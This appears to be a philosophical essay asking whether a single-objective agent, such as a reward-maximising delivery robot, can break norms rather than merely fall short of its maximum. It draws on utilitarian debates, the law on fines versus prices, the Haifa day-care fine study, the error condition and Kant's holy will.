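# Whether an agent with one objective can fail normatively, beyond falling short of its maximum

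## Falling short of a maximum and breaking a norm

Economists, moral philosophers and computer scientists often model an agent as something that ranks its options by a single quantity and pursues the one ranked highest. That quantity, which might be profit, human welfare or points in a video game, is the agent's *objective*. Such an agent can do badly by miscalculating, relying on poor information or ending its search too soon. A driver who runs a red light fails in a different way, because she has broken a rule even if she gets home sooner. The dispute is over whether an agent with one objective can also do wrong in this way, or whether it can only fall short of its maximum, for example by scoring 80 when 100 was possible.

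Philosophers have long debated this question, mostly in connection with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. The question has since become a practical one for engineers. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a growing body of work in which engineers treat moral good and evil as further goals for a machine, include those goals in the number it maximises, and leave the rest to standard training methods. For that work, it matters a good deal whether scoring high on the moral goals is the same as keeping to a norm.

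### Reward, policy and shortfall

Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training machines by trial and error, has the most explicit account of an agent with one objective. The agent finds itself in some state and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *reward function* gives a number to each such step: positive, negative or zero. A *policy* is the agent's rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. (The rule can involve chance, such as "turn left here seven times in ten".)

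An agent that follows a policy from start to finish collects a string of rewards, and its score is their sum. Because the environment is partly random, the sum differs from run to run, so the theory works with its probability-weighted average. Call this the expected total reward of the policy π:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the action the agent takes in it, R the reward function, and E the average over all possible random outcomes. The *optimal policy* is the one with the largest J. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that picking a policy this way is an instance of the more general principle of maximising expected utility. If a task never ends, the sum could grow without limit, so the usual adjustment is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps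 away counts for about 0.86. A delivery round ends when the day does, so the plain sum is enough here.

Does a best policy always exist? In the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, it does. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, recall the classic result that every such process has at least one optimal policy. (There can be ties.) So the maximum is well defined, and anyone who knows it can measure how far below it a given policy lies:

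shortfall = J(best policy) − J(policy followed)

The technical literature calls this shortfall *regret*, without implying remorse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines expected regret this way. *Reinforcement Learning* defines it more loosely, as the difference from a reference policy that need not be the best one. Under the looser definition, regret can be negative, because an agent can outperform a mediocre policy but not the best one.

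Shortfall is a property of the policy and does not depend on luck. If roadworks delay an agent that follows the best policy, and it finishes the day with half its usual score, its shortfall is still zero, because J averages over good days and bad. Shortfall is also ordinary. Abel and colleagues quote the field's standard textbook, according to which calling maximum reward an agent's goal means that the agent keeps trying to increase its reward, whether or not it ever reaches the maximum. An agent halfway through training has a large shortfall, and nobody concludes from this that it has broken a norm.

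For example, a company might reward its delivery robot with one point per parcel delivered. The robot can choose from three routes, one of which crosses a footpath that the town council has closed to traffic.

| Route | Deliveries | Crossings of the closed footpath | Shortfall on deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Route A is optimal if only deliveries count. The crossing doesn't affect the shortfalls in the last column, because the reward function's only input is parcels. The shortfalls would be the same if the council had left the path open, or if route A crossed it fifty times. The company could subtract points for each crossing, or remove route A from the list before scoring. People disagree in part about whether either step gives the robot a norm or only changes its calculation.

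### What the footpath rule adds

A *norm* sorts acts into those it forbids and those it permits, without scoring them. "Keep off the closed footpath", for example, separates route A from routes B and C. Some norms also require things, and when a norm requires something of a particular agent, that agent has a *duty*. A *violation* is an act or omission that a norm forbids, whatever its score.

By this measure, route A violates the norm with a shortfall of zero, while route C has by far the largest shortfall but violates nothing. A fourth route with nine deliveries and two crossings would fail in both ways. So, at least for this norm and this objective, we can't infer whether a route violates the norm from whether it falls short of the maximum, or vice versa.

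Philosophers call words such as "good", "bad", "better" and "best" *evaluative*, and words such as "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" *deontic*. Berker's *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* (2022) lists five differences between the two families. Knoks and Slavkovik present this list to engineers as a contrast between good/bad and right/wrong.

The most obvious difference is that goodness comes in degrees and being forbidden does not. Route B is better than route C by three parcels, but no route is somewhat forbidden, or more forbidden than another. Berker complains about a much-cited psychology experiment that had subjects rate actions from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"), since it is unclear what a 3 would mean. Two crossings are worse than one, but "worse" is an evaluative word, and a violation can be more or less serious even though an act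 either is a violation or isn't.

Good and bad also have a midpoint. If the company docked a point for each lost parcel, a round that delivered nothing and lost nothing would score zero and be neither good nor bad. Required and forbidden have no midpoint. Berker's example is a rescuer who can save a life with either of two antidotes. Giving the first one is optional, but nobody would place it halfway between forbidden and required. The two pairs are also opposed in different ways. According to Berker (2024), in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, a forbidden act is just one that isn't permitted, whereas badness is the reverse of goodness and more than its absence.

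The deontic terms also define one another. Saying that the robot is required to keep off the path means that it is not permitted to do otherwise. "Good" has no such counterpart, since it can be good to do something and also good to refrain.

The goodness of route B, which delivers ten parcels, does not depend on what other routes exist, but its deontic status may. Under a duty to serve as many customers as one lawfully can, B is required while A, B and C are the only routes. If a fourth lawful route with 11 deliveries opens, the same duty forbids B, though B itself has not changed. (Knoks and Slavkovik's summary table reverses this row, so that good and bad depend on the alternatives and right and wrong do not. Berker's own text and table agree with the version given here.) A flat ban like the one on the footpath does look like an exception, because it rules out route A however bad the other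 routes are. Berker is dismissive of absolute prohibitions in morality, but allows for them by claiming only that deontic status *typically* depends on the alternatives, while goodness does not.

Shortfall resembles both goodness and deontic status. It comes in degrees, as goodness does, but it depends on the alternatives, as deontic status does. If route A is closed, the shortfall of route B drops from 2 to 0, even though route B delivers no more parcels than before. Zero is a special point on the scale, and someone could forbid every shortfall above it. Someone else could draw the line at 3, which would permit route B and forbid route C. The delivery totals of 12, 10 and 7 give no reason to prefer either line. Treating a shortfall as a violation requires a further principle about how much shortfall is too much, and much of the dispute is about where that principle comes from and whether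 it can bind the agent.

### Three questions in "did it fail?"

People who ask whether the robot failed may mean any of three things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the parties mean different things.

*Does it fall below some standard?* This is easy to show. Route B falls below the maximum, route A falls below the footpath rule, and all three no doubt fall below other standards that someone could invent. Standards also conflict. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that the same act can be right by the law, right by the agent's self-interest, and morally wrong. Showing that an act falls below a standard therefore settles very little until someone explains why that standard applies to this agent.

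A standard is the agent's *own standard* if it comes from the agent's objective or commitments. It is an *outside standard* if it comes from someone or something else, such as the agent's designers, the function it serves, or the community it operates in. For the robot, "deliver as many parcels as possible" is the obvious candidate for an own standard, and the council's closure is an outside one.

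Falling short of a maximum and breaking a norm can be hard to tell apart in practice, as an example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows. Designers train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, rewarding it when it reaches the cheese. In nearly all of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that always headed for the corner would do almost as well in training as one that looked for the cheese, so training might produce a mouse that behaves as if the corner were its goal. The researchers prove that this can happen whenever the share of training mazes in which a corner-seeking mouse would miss the cheese is no larger than the margin of error that the training tolerates.

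Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, 1 per cent of the training mazes are telltale, and training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best attainable score. Suppose also that after release 90 per cent of mazes are telltale, and the corner-seeker loses more than 0.5 in each. Then some policy passes training and, after release, has a shortfall of zero on the corner goal but more than 0.45 on the cheese goal. The theorem establishes only that such a policy can pass training, but the standard training method did produce this kind of behaviour in the researchers' grid-world experiments.

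The mouse failed badly by the designers' standard, but not at all by the standard its behaviour suggests. The designers' standard was the reward function they trained it on, so nobody can simply infer an agent's own objective from the reward it received in training.

A more basic worry is whether a machine has standards of its own. Textbooks routinely present the goal a user specifies as the agent's own. Knoks and Slavkovik take this talk literally, but say they do so for illustration. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most philosophers hold that AI agents have no real goals and so cannot be expected to justify what they do. If that is right, every standard that applies to the delivery robot, including the number of parcels it delivers, comes from outside it.

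A human courier whose map predates the footpath's closure crosses it in good faith. She has broken the rule, but most people would not blame her. *What Is an Excuse* (2018) proposes that the criteria for whether an act is wrong differ from the criteria for whether the agent is to blame for it. In *Blame and Wrongdoing*, Brown (2017) calls the idea of blameless violation central to both ethics and the theory of knowledge, though explaining it has proved awkward. Brown considers cases where no weightier norm overrides the broken one, which excludes a courier who crosses the path to reach a dying man. She tests three leading explanations, based on the agent's beliefs, the agent's epistemic position, and expected value. All three run into trouble as accounts of both belief and action. The explanation remains open, but the distinction survives, so the fact that nobody could blame the robot is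 a poor argument that it violated nothing.

Berker puts "blameworthy" in a third family, the *fitting*, where it means that blame would be an apt response.

Ordinary people seem more willing than philosophers to blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on this. In one, participants read short stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, they attributed more wrongness to the AI system, but not to the company, programmers or users behind it. In another, a human, a group and an AI-driven robot drew roughly similar amounts of blame. These results are evidence about how people respond to stories, but they do not settle whether the response is appropriate, and they bear even less on whether an agent with one objective is subject to norms.

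### The main answers

The positions that philosophers and computer scientists have taken, or could take, come down to these:

- The duty just is to bring about the best available result, so any avoidable shortfall is already a violation.
- A principle can be a norm for an agent only if the agent can fail to follow it (the *error condition*), so an agent that cannot help but maximise has no norm to break.
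- Violation takes something that a single scale leaves out, such as a second value that the agent scores separately or a limit that holds before any scoring begins.
- Further values make no difference in principle, because a single reward can express any goal whatever, a claim that Abel and colleagues discuss under its usual name, the *reward hypothesis*.
- People can evaluate a system against norms even if optimisation fully determines what it does, but norms can never govern such a system, as Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, contends.
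- The standard that makes a failure normative comes from outside, from designers, function or community, and it applies to the agent whatever the agent happens to maximise.

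## Whether a single scale of value can contain a duty

The delivery totals of 12, 10 and 7 rank the robot's three routes but do not determine how low a total must be for a route to be wrong. Consequentialists, who judge an act morally by how good its results are, have long had the same problem with well-being. Most of them hold that any act short of the best available is wrong. Others hold that an act is permissible if its results are good enough, and a few deny that any threshold separates right acts from wrong ones.

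### The best option as the duty

According to Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, most consequentialists since the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick have held that an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative open to the agent, and wrong otherwise. Norcross wants to change this tradition. If parcels stand in for well-being, the traditional view makes route A the robot's duty and routes B and C both wrong. Route C is worse than route B but no more wrong, because any shortfall is a violation.

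The view is attractive partly because nobody has to pick a number. Being the tallest person in a room is not a matter of degree, even though height is, and the scale of parcels also has a top. The view also explains why duties typically depend on the alternatives. It rests on the simple thought that if an agent could have done more good without making anyone worse off, it is hard to see what could justify doing less.

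Doing the most good often requires sacrifice. Norcross describes a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village and could go to help at great risk to himself. If duty always requires doing the most good, and going would do that, then staying home is wrong, and nobody can ever do more than duty requires. Most people find this too harsh. A utilitarian can answer that morality is that demanding. Norcross thinks this answer is perfectly respectable, since common sense has been wrong before, as when it assigned women a lower moral status than men.

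The logician John Horty gave the idea that agents ought to do what is optimal a precise form in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), which researchers on machine learning still cite, for instance in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). In his models an agent faces many possible futures, each with a value. An action narrows these futures down without selecting one, because chance and other agents settle the rest. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well however the rest of the world behaves, and the reverse is not true. The optimal actions are those that no other action dominates. When the agent has finitely many options, the definition of duty is then:

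the agent ought to bring about X ⇔ every optimal action guarantees X

With fixed totals of 12, 10 and 7, route A is the only optimal action, so the robot ought to deliver 12 parcels. It also ought to cross the closed footpath, because route A guarantees a crossing. The logic derives duties only from the values it is given, and these values count only parcels, so the second result is not a defect in the logic.

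Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the drawbridge on route A is up or down. Route A lets it deliver 12 parcels when the bridge is down and 4 when it is up, while routes B and C always yield 10 and 7. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is better in one case, so the robot may take either. Route C is forbidden, because Horty's definition requires a single alternative that is at least as good whether the bridge is up or down, and route B is one. Horty wanted his theory to leave choices like the one between A and B open. A gambler who can stake five dollars for a chance of ten does not have a duty to bet merely because the best possible future is one in which she bets and wins.

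A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, compares averages. If the bridge is down nine days in ten, route A averages 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2 parcels, and an agent that must maximise its expected total has to take it. So "the best option is the duty" has at least two versions, and they disagree about whether route B is wrong. (Abarca and Broersen have since worked out a logic in Horty's tradition that uses beliefs and expected utility.)

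Knoks and Slavkovik apply the maximising idea to reinforcement learning, beginning with an agent whose reward function represents its self-interest. A step, meaning one action in one state, is good for the agent if its reward is positive, bad if it is negative and otherwise neutral. A step is right, and the agent ought to take it, if it is part of the optimal policy. A step can therefore be both bad and right. If the company deducts points for fuel, the robot gets a negative reward for driving back to the depot for a second load, but the optimal policy may include the drive.

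Rewards cannot be right or wrong on this account, because they come in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik consider treating them as reasons instead, so that a negative reward is a reason against the step that earns it. They see two difficulties. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, but a step has only one reward. Reasons such as promises and harms also differ in kind, so it is doubtful that they are just numbers to add up.

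Their definition of a right step needs repair. J is the expected total reward from the starting state, so it does not depend on what a policy would have the robot do in states it never reaches. Suppose the best policies never send the robot into a certain industrial estate. One of them might still have it circle the estate until the battery dies if it were ever there, and the definition would count each lap as right. The definition should instead require a policy that does best from every state, including those a faultless robot would never reach. The standard theory provides such a policy. The definition then also covers what is right after a mistake, as moral rules do when they require someone who has broken a promise to apologize.

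According to Knoks and Slavkovik, the reward function "together with the implicit call to maximize" turns the ranking into a standard. The call to maximise is separate from the reward function, since one could keep every number in the function and replace the call with one to reach nine deliveries, or remove it altogether.

The proposal for morality is a second reward function that works in the same way. Suppose it subtracts one point per crossing and counts nothing else. Routes B and C then tie for the maximum at zero, and route A, at minus one, is the only wrong choice. This result matches the footpath rule, so a single scale can sort acts just as a norm does, but whoever wrote the function already knew the rule.

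An early attempt at machine ethics shows how much the ranking of acts depends on the numbers assigned to them. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), which Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman imagine an agent that does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is, and the agent can ask a companion first. At even odds, and if mistakes earn nothing, baking without asking averages 0.5 points, killing without asking 1.5, and asking first 2. On the maximising view, asking first is therefore right and both alternatives are wrong, but killing without asking ranks above baking without asking because it has the higher average.

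### A ranking without a line

Norcross thinks utilitarians should rank actions from better to worse without drawing a line between right and wrong. Suppose Jones has a duty to give 10 per cent of his income to charity. Going from 9 to 10 per cent brings the poor as much extra money as going from 11 to 12. A utilitarian who could persuade a donor to make either increase would put the same effort into both, because she cares only about the money reaching people who need it. Yet under the duty, the first increase would take Jones from acting wrongly to acting rightly, while the second would only make him slightly more generous.

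He then supposes that the duty is to give $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Only Smith is considering an amount that would fulfill the duty, but a dollar more is at stake with Jones, so no utilitarian would consider Smith the more important one to persuade. The same holds for parcels. Suppose someone has time to call only one of two dispatchers, the first hesitating between routes A and B and the second between B and C. Persuading the first would turn a wrong choice into the right one and gain two parcels. Persuading the second would only replace one wrong choice with another, but it would gain three parcels, so anyone who cares about parcels would call the second.

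Norcross argues against giving special importance to the gap between the best option and the second best, as a maximiser might want to. People care a great deal about the gap between first and second place in a race, even when it is a fraction of a second, but he regards this as a convention. We also give medals to the top three, and could just as well honour them equally. He even doubts that the zero point on the scale of value matters much. In his example, one powerful being is about to choose by coin toss between a world with a value of +1 and one with −1, while another is choosing between +1 and +1 billion. If you can persuade only one of them to take the better option, it should obviously be the second being, although only the first might create a bad world.

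For a scalar utilitarian, the basic moral fact about an act is how good it is compared with the alternatives, and there is no further fact about whether it is right. Norcross notes that his argument doesn't affect rules like "keep your promises". An act either keeps a promise or doesn't, and for someone who cares about promises, that is a real difference between two acts, however similar they are otherwise. For the same reason, the argument doesn't affect the footpath rule.

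The maximiser can point out that being best is not a matter of degree either. Norcross anticipates this and asks why a utilitarian should care about producing the maximum, or any other particular amount. A better reply is that the person calling the dispatchers also has a duty to do the most good she can with one call, so maximisers agree with Norcross that she should call the second dispatcher. Their view does not require producing as many right acts as possible. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, makes the related point that the argument from equal differences shows only that a consequentialist does not care about permissibility. He also sees no problem in deriving absolutes such as right and wrong from properties that come in degrees. *Is Norcross Right about Right* likewise finds the case against maximising and satisficing accounts unpersuasive.

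I think the reply succeeds only as a defence of consistency, because it arguably leaves the word "wrong" adding very little. If even the maximiser has no reason to care which side of the line an act falls on, then calling route B wrong just means that some other route delivers more, which the table of shortfalls already showed.

Linking wrongness to blame might give the word "wrong" more content. John Stuart Mill wrote that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, if only by their own conscience. Norcross objects that "ought" here either brings back the notion it was meant to explain or means that punishing the person would do the most good. The second reading gives absurd results. In his example, Agnes has always done as much good as she could. Making her a scapegoat might still be useful, but that would not show that she had done wrong.

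A maximiser might instead say that "right" just means "what there is most reason to do". But then people who believe in going beyond the call of duty would be confused about the meaning of a word, which Norcross finds very hard to believe. They seem to disagree with utilitarians about morality.

Norcross argues that a morality without demands can still guide people, contrary to a common complaint about the scalar view, because reasons guide by degrees. You have a stronger reason to choose cauliflower over pizza if it is much better for you than if it is slightly better. Lawlor agrees that a scalar theory can guide action to an extent. Similarly, a training algorithm searching for a higher J only has to compare policies, and a verdict of "wrong" would add nothing to the search. Norcross does allow that societies might be happier if their members believed in a sharp line between right and wrong.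 Where to draw the line would then be a practical matter and could vary between societies.

### Good enough

Michael Slote, who coined the term "scalar morality", also developed a view on which an act can be right without being the best available. In *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985), he describes a hotel manager who finds a poor family stranded outside late at night and gives them a free cabin. The manager picks one that will do nicely, without checking the list for the best one available. It would be odd to accuse him of wrongdoing. Philosophers call this policy of aiming for what is good enough *satisficing*.

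If nine deliveries are enough, routes A and B pass and route C fails. Route B still has a shortfall of 2, but this is no longer a violation, and a robot that takes route A does more than it has to. Likewise, the doctor is permitted to stay at home. This matches ordinary moral opinion much better than the maximising view does.

Setting the threshold at nine, rather than eight or ten, needs a justification. One satisficing approach that Norcross describes lets the threshold vary with how much the agent would have to sacrifice and how much good is at stake. The doctor need not risk his life, but if he could save the villagers by posting a box of tablets, he would have to post it. That seems sensible for doctors, but the robot sacrifices nothing by taking route A, so the same reasoning would raise its threshold back to 12.

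Or perhaps the company has promised nine customers that their parcels will arrive today. Then the threshold of nine is not arbitrary, which supports Lawlor against Norcross's claim that every threshold is. But it comes from the promise, and the robot could not have found it by studying the totals. The time spent searching can also justify settling for less. If finding a better route takes an hour of computing, it may be sensible to stop at the first one that yields nine deliveries. But stopping is then the best option once that hour is counted, so the satisficer is a maximiser that takes search time into account.

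Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) raises the more damaging objection that satisficing permits agents to go out of their way to prevent a better result. Suppose the robot is nearing the end of route A and is about to have delivered all 12 parcels, but it tips two of them into a canal and finishes with ten. Ten is more than nine, so under satisficing it has done nothing wrong, even though dumping the parcels benefited nobody and delivering all 12 would have taken less effort.

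The maximising view forbids the dumping, and the scalar view ranks it two parcels below finishing the round. A satisficer who looks only at delivery totals can't object to the dumping without objecting to route B, which also yields ten parcels. She could permit less than the best only when the best would require a sacrifice from the agent, but Bradley argues that versions based on personal sacrifice fail as well. She could also ban deliberately destroying parcels. That would rule out dumping them in the canal, but like the footpath rule, it prohibits a type of act rather than setting a point on the scale.

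### Penalties as prices

If the line can't come from the scale of parcels, the company might try to put the footpath rule into the score by subtracting one point per crossing. Route A now scores 11 and route B still scores 10, so the best policy still crosses the path. With a penalty of three points, route A would drop to 9 and the best policy would keep off the path. How large the penalty has to be is a separate problem, but there is an argument that no penalty of any size amounts to a prohibition, because a penalty only sets how many points the company must gain by crossing to justify it.

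The argument has a long history in law. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, advised students to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man doesn't care whether the state fines him or taxes him for doing something, as long as the sum is the same. The robot is a purer case than any human criminal, because it doesn't fear disgrace and a crossing affects its choice only through the points it loses.

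The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that this picture leaves out most of what law is for. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he points out that a fine and a tax can take the same amount of money from the same person, but only the fine involves an offence, the breach of a rule meant to guide conduct. A driver who has paid a speeding fine still should not have been speeding, whereas one who has paid a toll has done everything required of her. Hart adds that when inflation makes a fine trivial, people pay it cheerfully and come to think of it as a mere tax, because they no longer see the rule as a serious standard.

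The economist Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), defined a price as money paid for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a detriment the law imposes for doing what is forbidden. A price typically rises smoothly with the amount of the activity, while a sanction takes effect abruptly at the legal line. People therefore tend to stay just on the lawful side, and modest changes in the size of the sanction hardly affect their behavior.

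A reward function can easily copy that shape. Designers could deduct nothing when the robot passes within a metre of the path and many points when it puts a wheel on the path. So a single scale can represent Cooter's contrast in behaviour, but not Hart's contrast between an offence and a taxable activity. For example, designers often deduct a little for every step a maze-solving agent takes, so that it hurries, but they have not forbidden it to move. If the deductions for a step and for crossing the path are both one point, they enter the sum in exactly the same way, and one has to ask the designers which of them stands for a rule.

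There is some evidence that law-abiding people do more than give breaking the law a large negative value, as defenders of the single scale may claim. UniDistance's *Normen als Verpflichtungen* describes a laboratory experiment in which legal norms reduced people's search for self-serving information and compliance was high, whether the norm required generosity or selfishness. High compliance could simply reflect a large negative value. The drop in searching is stronger evidence, because someone weighing a norm against her own gain has a reason to find out how much she would gain. The researchers conclude that legal norms work as obligations rather than as one more disadvantage to weigh.

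### Fines at the day-care centres

The best-known evidence that a fine can act as a price is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as controls. Parents who were at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, which was added to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. At the time, the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

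Averaged over the centres, the weekly number of late pick-ups developed as follows:

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Before the fine, the two groups did not differ significantly in lateness. Lateness then doubled in the fined group and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini still expect that a large enough fine would have kept parents punctual.

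The title suggests that parents had been observing a norm and that the fine replaced it with a price. On this idea, as Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup put it in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, people may come to see the prohibition as permission in exchange for payment. Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation of this kind. Parents may at first have regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness they ought not to exploit, but once it had a price, they bought as much as suited them. To explain why lateness did not fall when the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms for three facts isn't ideal. They find some support in another experiment, in which they paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who got a further 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse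 than those who were not told of any extra money.

But the researchers also offer an explanation that involves no norms. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, and parents may have feared something drastic, such as the centre expelling their child. In the researchers' model, some owners are strict enough to expel a child and others can only charge a fine. An owner who announces a fine reveals that she is one of the mild ones. Parents who value the convenience of being late more than the fine then come late as much as they like, and they continue after the fine ends because they remember what they learned. Suppose a late pick-up is worth 15 shekels to a father who sees a 1 per cent risk of an expulsion that would cost him 3,000. His expected cost is 30 shekels, so he comes on time. When he learns from the fine that the true cost is 10, he starts coming late.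 Such a father was Holmes's bad man all along, and the fine changed only his estimate of what lateness would cost him.

Gneezy and Rustichini concede that they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. (They also mention that a parent may feel freer to be late when others are late too, since the teacher has to stay anyway.) So even if the numbers are right, the study does not establish its title's claim that a fine is a price.

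Some people doubt the numbers. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by the economics website Econlib in 2005, complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In a message published on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (*Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, 2024), Nick Brown found it suspicious that the number of children at each centre apparently never changed. A commenter there replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which may just be sloppy reporting.

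A 1998 draft of Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* also includes a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness barely changed, with 6.25 late pick-ups a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The published version leaves this centre out. According to a footnote, the researchers dropped two centres because of incomplete records. Including the seventh centre lowers the averages to 7.8, 14.9 and 16.8, so the rise doesn't depend on leaving it out.

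Partly in response to Rubinstein, Gneezy and Rustichini ran the study again and had the centres' managers agree to take his calls. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short draft, reports the same pattern at ten centres over 18 weeks. It also tracked individual families and found that lateness increased more among those who had already been late more often. A later survey experiment, *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, found the opposite, according to an abstract quoted by another commenter on Gelman's blog. Respondents who imagined themselves in the parents' position said that a fine would make them more punctual. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* acknowledges that people may behave differently in real life. I would give the field data more weight on what parents do, since the survey measures what people expect of themselves, but both field studies come from the same two researchers.

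The robot could not react as the parents did if its reward function were fixed and known to it. A penalty lowers the score of route A without changing the scores of routes B and C, so it can never make crossing the best option if it wasn't already. A robot that was unsure of its rewards could behave like the father. If it had expected a penalty of 100 points and then learned that the true figure was 1, it might well start to cross. It would do so because its estimate of the penalty had changed, which would not show that it had ever treated the closure as a rule.

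The day-care studies can show at most that people respond differently to a prohibition than to a price of the same size. They don't settle whether a machine could do so, or whether the parents who paid did anything wrong. The contract still gave four o'clock as closing time, and a count of late arrivals can't show whether the parents' duty to be on time had lapsed or more of them were now breaking it.

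## Whether a maximiser can break the rule that tells it to maximise

The parents in Haifa were at least able to come late, and a closing time that nobody could miss would hardly be a rule. Many philosophers accept a general version of this requirement, the *error condition*, under which a principle can be a norm for an agent only if the agent can fail to follow it. Fix (2019), in *The Error Condition*, explains this by contrasting norms with laws of nature. If fruit fell faster than a formula for gravity allows, physicists would have to give up the formula, whereas a tourist who drives down Route 66 on the left breaks American traffic law without changing it.

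A perfect maximiser seems more like the fruit than the tourist. Suppose the delivery robot's program stores the totals 12, 10 and 7 and always selects the largest. We can then predict the robot's behaviour from the rule "Take the route with the most deliveries" as reliably as we can predict an apple's fall from the formula. If the robot can't do anything else, the error condition implies that the rule is not a norm for it, so the robot neither keeps the rule nor breaks it.

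### Kant's holy will

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that the requirements of reason take the form of imperatives, sentences with an "ought" in them, for human beings because we have inclinations that can pull us away from those requirements. A *holy will*, such as God's, wants the good by its own nature, so Kant thought that imperatives, and the word "ought", do not apply to it.

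Kant holds that the moral law applies to every rational being, including God. A holy will already acts in accordance with the law, so the law is still a standard for perfect beings, though it doesn't command them. Similarly, nobody needs to order the faultless robot to take route A, but route B would still have a shortfall of 2 if the robot took it.

How much the error condition excludes depends on what "can fail" means. *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (Lavin 2004) distinguishes two readings. On the *logical* reading, an agent can fail if some kind of action would violate the principle. On the *imperatival* reading, the agent must also be able to perform that action. The faultless robot meets the logical condition, because taking route B would violate the rule, but not the imperatival one, because its program never selects route B. Most real machines meet both. A robot with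 a faulty sensor or a half-trained policy often takes the wrong route, so the error condition gives no reason to exempt ordinary optimisers from the rule.

If an observer takes whatever the robot does to be its objective, nothing the robot could do would count as breaking the rule, so the rule fails even the logical test.

### Ends read off from behaviour

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) attacks the view, common in economics, that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of her own desires and that doing so is nothing more than taking the means to her ends. But "take the means to your ends" does not specify which ends to have, whereas the maximising rule requires her to put the largest total satisfaction ahead of any single desire that conflicts with it. To treat the two rules as the same, a defender of the view has to deny that such conflicts are real, and so claims that people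 really want only the things that would together satisfy them most.

This commits the defender to the odd view that a heroin addict doesn't really want the heroin, in the same sense that someone who reaches for a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass. Korsgaard finds this hilarious as psychology.

Her more important objection is that, on this view, nobody ever breaks the rule when judged by their own beliefs. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to the vinegar is not irrational, because her action makes sense given her false belief about what is in the glass. If the addict is like her, he too is mistaken about something, namely what will make him happy. The same goes for everyone else who acts against their own interests.

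According to Korsgaard, a rule that people can't knowingly break only describes them. If the rule is to pursue your own happiness, it amounts to the claim that people stop wanting a thing once they see that it is bad for their happiness. "You ought to see a dentist" would then be a prediction that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you, not a recommendation. The rule about taking the means to an end also becomes a description if, whenever a person fails to take the means, we conclude that she did not want the end or did not know how to reach it. Similarly, if an observer sees the robot take route B and infers that its only goal was to drive route B, nothing the robot does can count as a mistake.

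So an agent must be able to have an end that it is failing to pursue. Something must then make it the agent's end at that moment, and a desire does not seem to be enough. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, observes that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to things one merely happens to desire. Korsgaard's answer is that people have an end when they commit themselves to it, and that the commitment extends to later occasions when they will be tempted to give up. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) she argues that the rule about means cannot stand alone. Unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any. (*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper on Kant, defends the opposite view.)

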